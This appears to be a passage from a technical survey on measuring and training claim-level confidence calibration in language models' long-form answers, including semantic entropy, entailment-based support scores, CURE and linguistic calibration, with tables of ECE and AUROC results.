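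The researchers compared this score with two alternatives. For the self-check baseline, they gave GPT-4 the preceding text and the claim, and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. GPT-4 answered only yes or no, so this method could sort the claims into just two groups. For a version of P(True), they gave GPT-4 a question, the fresh answers and the original claim, and asked whether the claim was true. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they asked ten times and used the share of "yes" replies.

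Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both baselines. It also gave the highest accuracy on the remaining claims when the system rejected fewer than 20% of all claims, but P(True) was slightly more accurate at higher rejection rates. Of the 150 claims, 70% were true, so a perfect ranking would reach an accuracy of 87.5% after rejecting 20% and 100% after rejecting 30%. Removing most of the false claims would therefore require a rejection rate at which P(True) was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy.

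The test is small. After 30 rejections, one more or one fewer correct claim changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and claims about the same person may be wrong for the same reason. The experiment measured how well the scores rank claims, but not whether the scores are calibrated. The procedure also takes a lot of computation because it requires 18 short answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography.

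### Errors in claims and questions

Farquhar and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's division into claims in every case, but they identified the question-writing step as the main source of error. Because some questions missed obvious aspects of the claim, the researchers ran the question-writing prompt twice.

A question can also have several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If three fresh answers each name a different one of these other professions, they differ from each other and from the original claim, so the entropy is at its maximum although nothing is wrong. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this but reveals the answer. A sentence that lists all her professions leads to a better question, because the full list is the only right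 answer.

The size of the claims matters because very small claims often make bad questions, while larger ones may mix true and false statements. Bouchard and colleagues tested question-based scoring on biographies and on short texts about science and geography. The method's AUROC for single claims was between 0.56 and 0.65, even with the best way of comparing answers. Questions written from whole sentences did better in seven of ten combinations of model and data set, although errors in sentences are generally harder to detect.

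This is not a direct test of the 2024 method, because Bouchard and colleagues used smaller claims than Farquhar and colleagues did, and one question per claim instead of six.

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 also had the preceding part of the biography in its context when it answered the questions. If an early sentence gave the person the wrong profession, the new answers might all fit that profession, making later false claims look consistent.

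### Checking claims against other passages

A simpler method, which doesn't use questions, samples several complete passages and counts how many support each claim from the original. Bouchard and colleagues did this with ten passages and an entailment classifier. They obtained AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.79, higher than those from question-based scoring in every combination they tested.

This brings back the problem of topic choice, since a passage may fail to support a claim because it covers something else. Suppose four of ten passages support a claim, one contradicts it and five don't mention it. The confidence is 0.4 if all ten count, but 0.8 if only the five that mention it do. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found the second method much less reliable, though it seems fairer. The table gives the claim-level ECE for Llama 3 8B Instruct on biographies, LongFact (questions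 on 38 topics) and WildHallu (subjects raised by chatbot users).

| Confidence in a claim | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among all passages | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Support among passages that mention it | 0.374 | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| P(True) | 0.326 | 0.143 | 0.192 |
| Model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Support among all passages, combined with rating | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.043 |

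A likely reason is that other passages seldom repeat an invented detail, but they seldom contradict it either. A claim's absence from the other passages is therefore evidence against it, though imperfect evidence, because true but minor details also go unmentioned. Asking for longer biographies would probably raise the measured confidence in such details, even if the model were no more certain of them.

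The combined score in the last row is a weighted average whose weights depend on how much the two scores differ. The researchers chose its settings using separate examples. The model's own rating is also more useful with larger models. On biographies, its ECE was 0.106 for Llama 3 70B and 0.268 for the 8B version.

Calibration can also change within an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks in which the correctness of each part is known in advance. With average token probability as the confidence measure, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Methods that reassigned confidence values bin by bin had high error at the start of an answer but much lower error through most of it.

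Tests on newer models show the same contrast between ranking and calibration as tests on short answers. Bouchard and colleagues found that claim-level scores rarely had an ECE below 0.1, and consider the scores better suited to filtering than to estimating probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of its biographies from 72% to about 90%. The resulting biographies are shorter, and a language model has to rewrite them from the remaining claims.

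Biographies suit these checks because many of their claims can be judged separately, whereas each step in a mathematical solution depends on earlier ones. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari et al., 2026) compared several ways of checking GPT-4o's solutions to competition problems against other samples. The methods were good at detecting wrong solutions but poor at recognising correct ones. About 86% of the solutions contained errors, so a method that flagged every solution would have been right most of the time.

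### Training models to state confidence in each claim

Developers can also train a model to attach a confidence to each part of its answer, which avoids repeated sampling. *LoVeC* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) instead trains confidence separately from accuracy.

The CURE method first teaches the model to list its claims with a confidence for each. A fact-checking system then labels the claims, and another language model corrects the confidences without changing the claims. Preference tuning trains the model to prefer the corrected version over the original. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards true claims but excludes the tokens that express confidence from the update. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on FactBench, a set of varied factual requests, and on biographies.

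| Stage | FactBench ECE | FactBench AUROC | Biographies ECE | Biographies AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, token probabilities | 0.162 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After learning the format | 0.157 | 0.605 | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After confidence training | 0.159 | 0.648 | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After accuracy training | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.189 | 0.676 |

CURE improved both measures on FactBench, but on biographies the original model's token probabilities were better calibrated and ranked claims slightly better. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's low ECE to uniformly low confidence combined with low accuracy. That can't be the full explanation, because uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5. CURE did raise accuracy on biographies, from 45.7% to 65.9%. With Qwen3 4B, a newer reasoning model, AUROC on FactBench rose from 0.512 to 0.661, but ECE on biographies was still 0.256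 after training.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together. For a claim with stated confidence p, where z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, the reward was

$$r = z + 1 - (z - p)^2 - \epsilon$$

The constant ε discourages the model from adding weak claims. For any given claim, the average reward is highest when p equals the chance that the claim is true, yet about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. This may be because overconfidence has little effect on the reward. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 0.95 instead of 0.7 lowers the average reward by only 0.06. At a confidence of 0.7, the reward for a true claim is 1.4 higher than for a false one. Training compares whole answers, so differences in their claims probably outweigh differences in calibration. Even so, the best version of the joint reward had an ECE of 0.143 on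 FactBench, close to CURE's 0.136. CURE's advantage in AUROC was larger (0.667 compared with 0.621).

### Calibrating the reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a long answer by the predictions a reader makes after reading it. For example, a doctor might read a model's clinical note and then estimate the probability of each possible diagnosis. The model is linguistically calibrated if those estimates are calibrated. The definitions for classifiers apply to the reader's estimates even when a passage makes many claims, because each question about it has its own set of possible answers.

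Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another language model summarise them, with wording that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one musical group and 5% another, the summary would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a possibility. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

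The second step was reinforcement learning, which rewarded text more when the reader's estimates had a lower log loss. Human readers would be too slow for training, so a neural network extracted the possible answers from the text and gave each a probability. The reward included a penalty when these probabilities did not sum to 1.

On trivia questions, human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a Llama model trained only for accuracy, and accuracy was similar or better. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement in calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions. This model's calibration error was comparable to that of GPT-4, which was far more accurate.

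The researchers then asked the models for biographies of 500 people, a task not included in the training. They converted phrases in the text into probabilities and checked each claim. The models were better calibrated and more accurate than those trained without confidence statements, but Band and colleagues note that they also tended to make less precise claims. A vague claim is easier to get right, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from leaving out useful detail.

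The result also depends on the reader. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the text but differs from ordinary reading. Readers also interpret words differently. If one reader takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, they can't both make calibrated forecasts from the same text. Stating a percentage removes that ambiguity.
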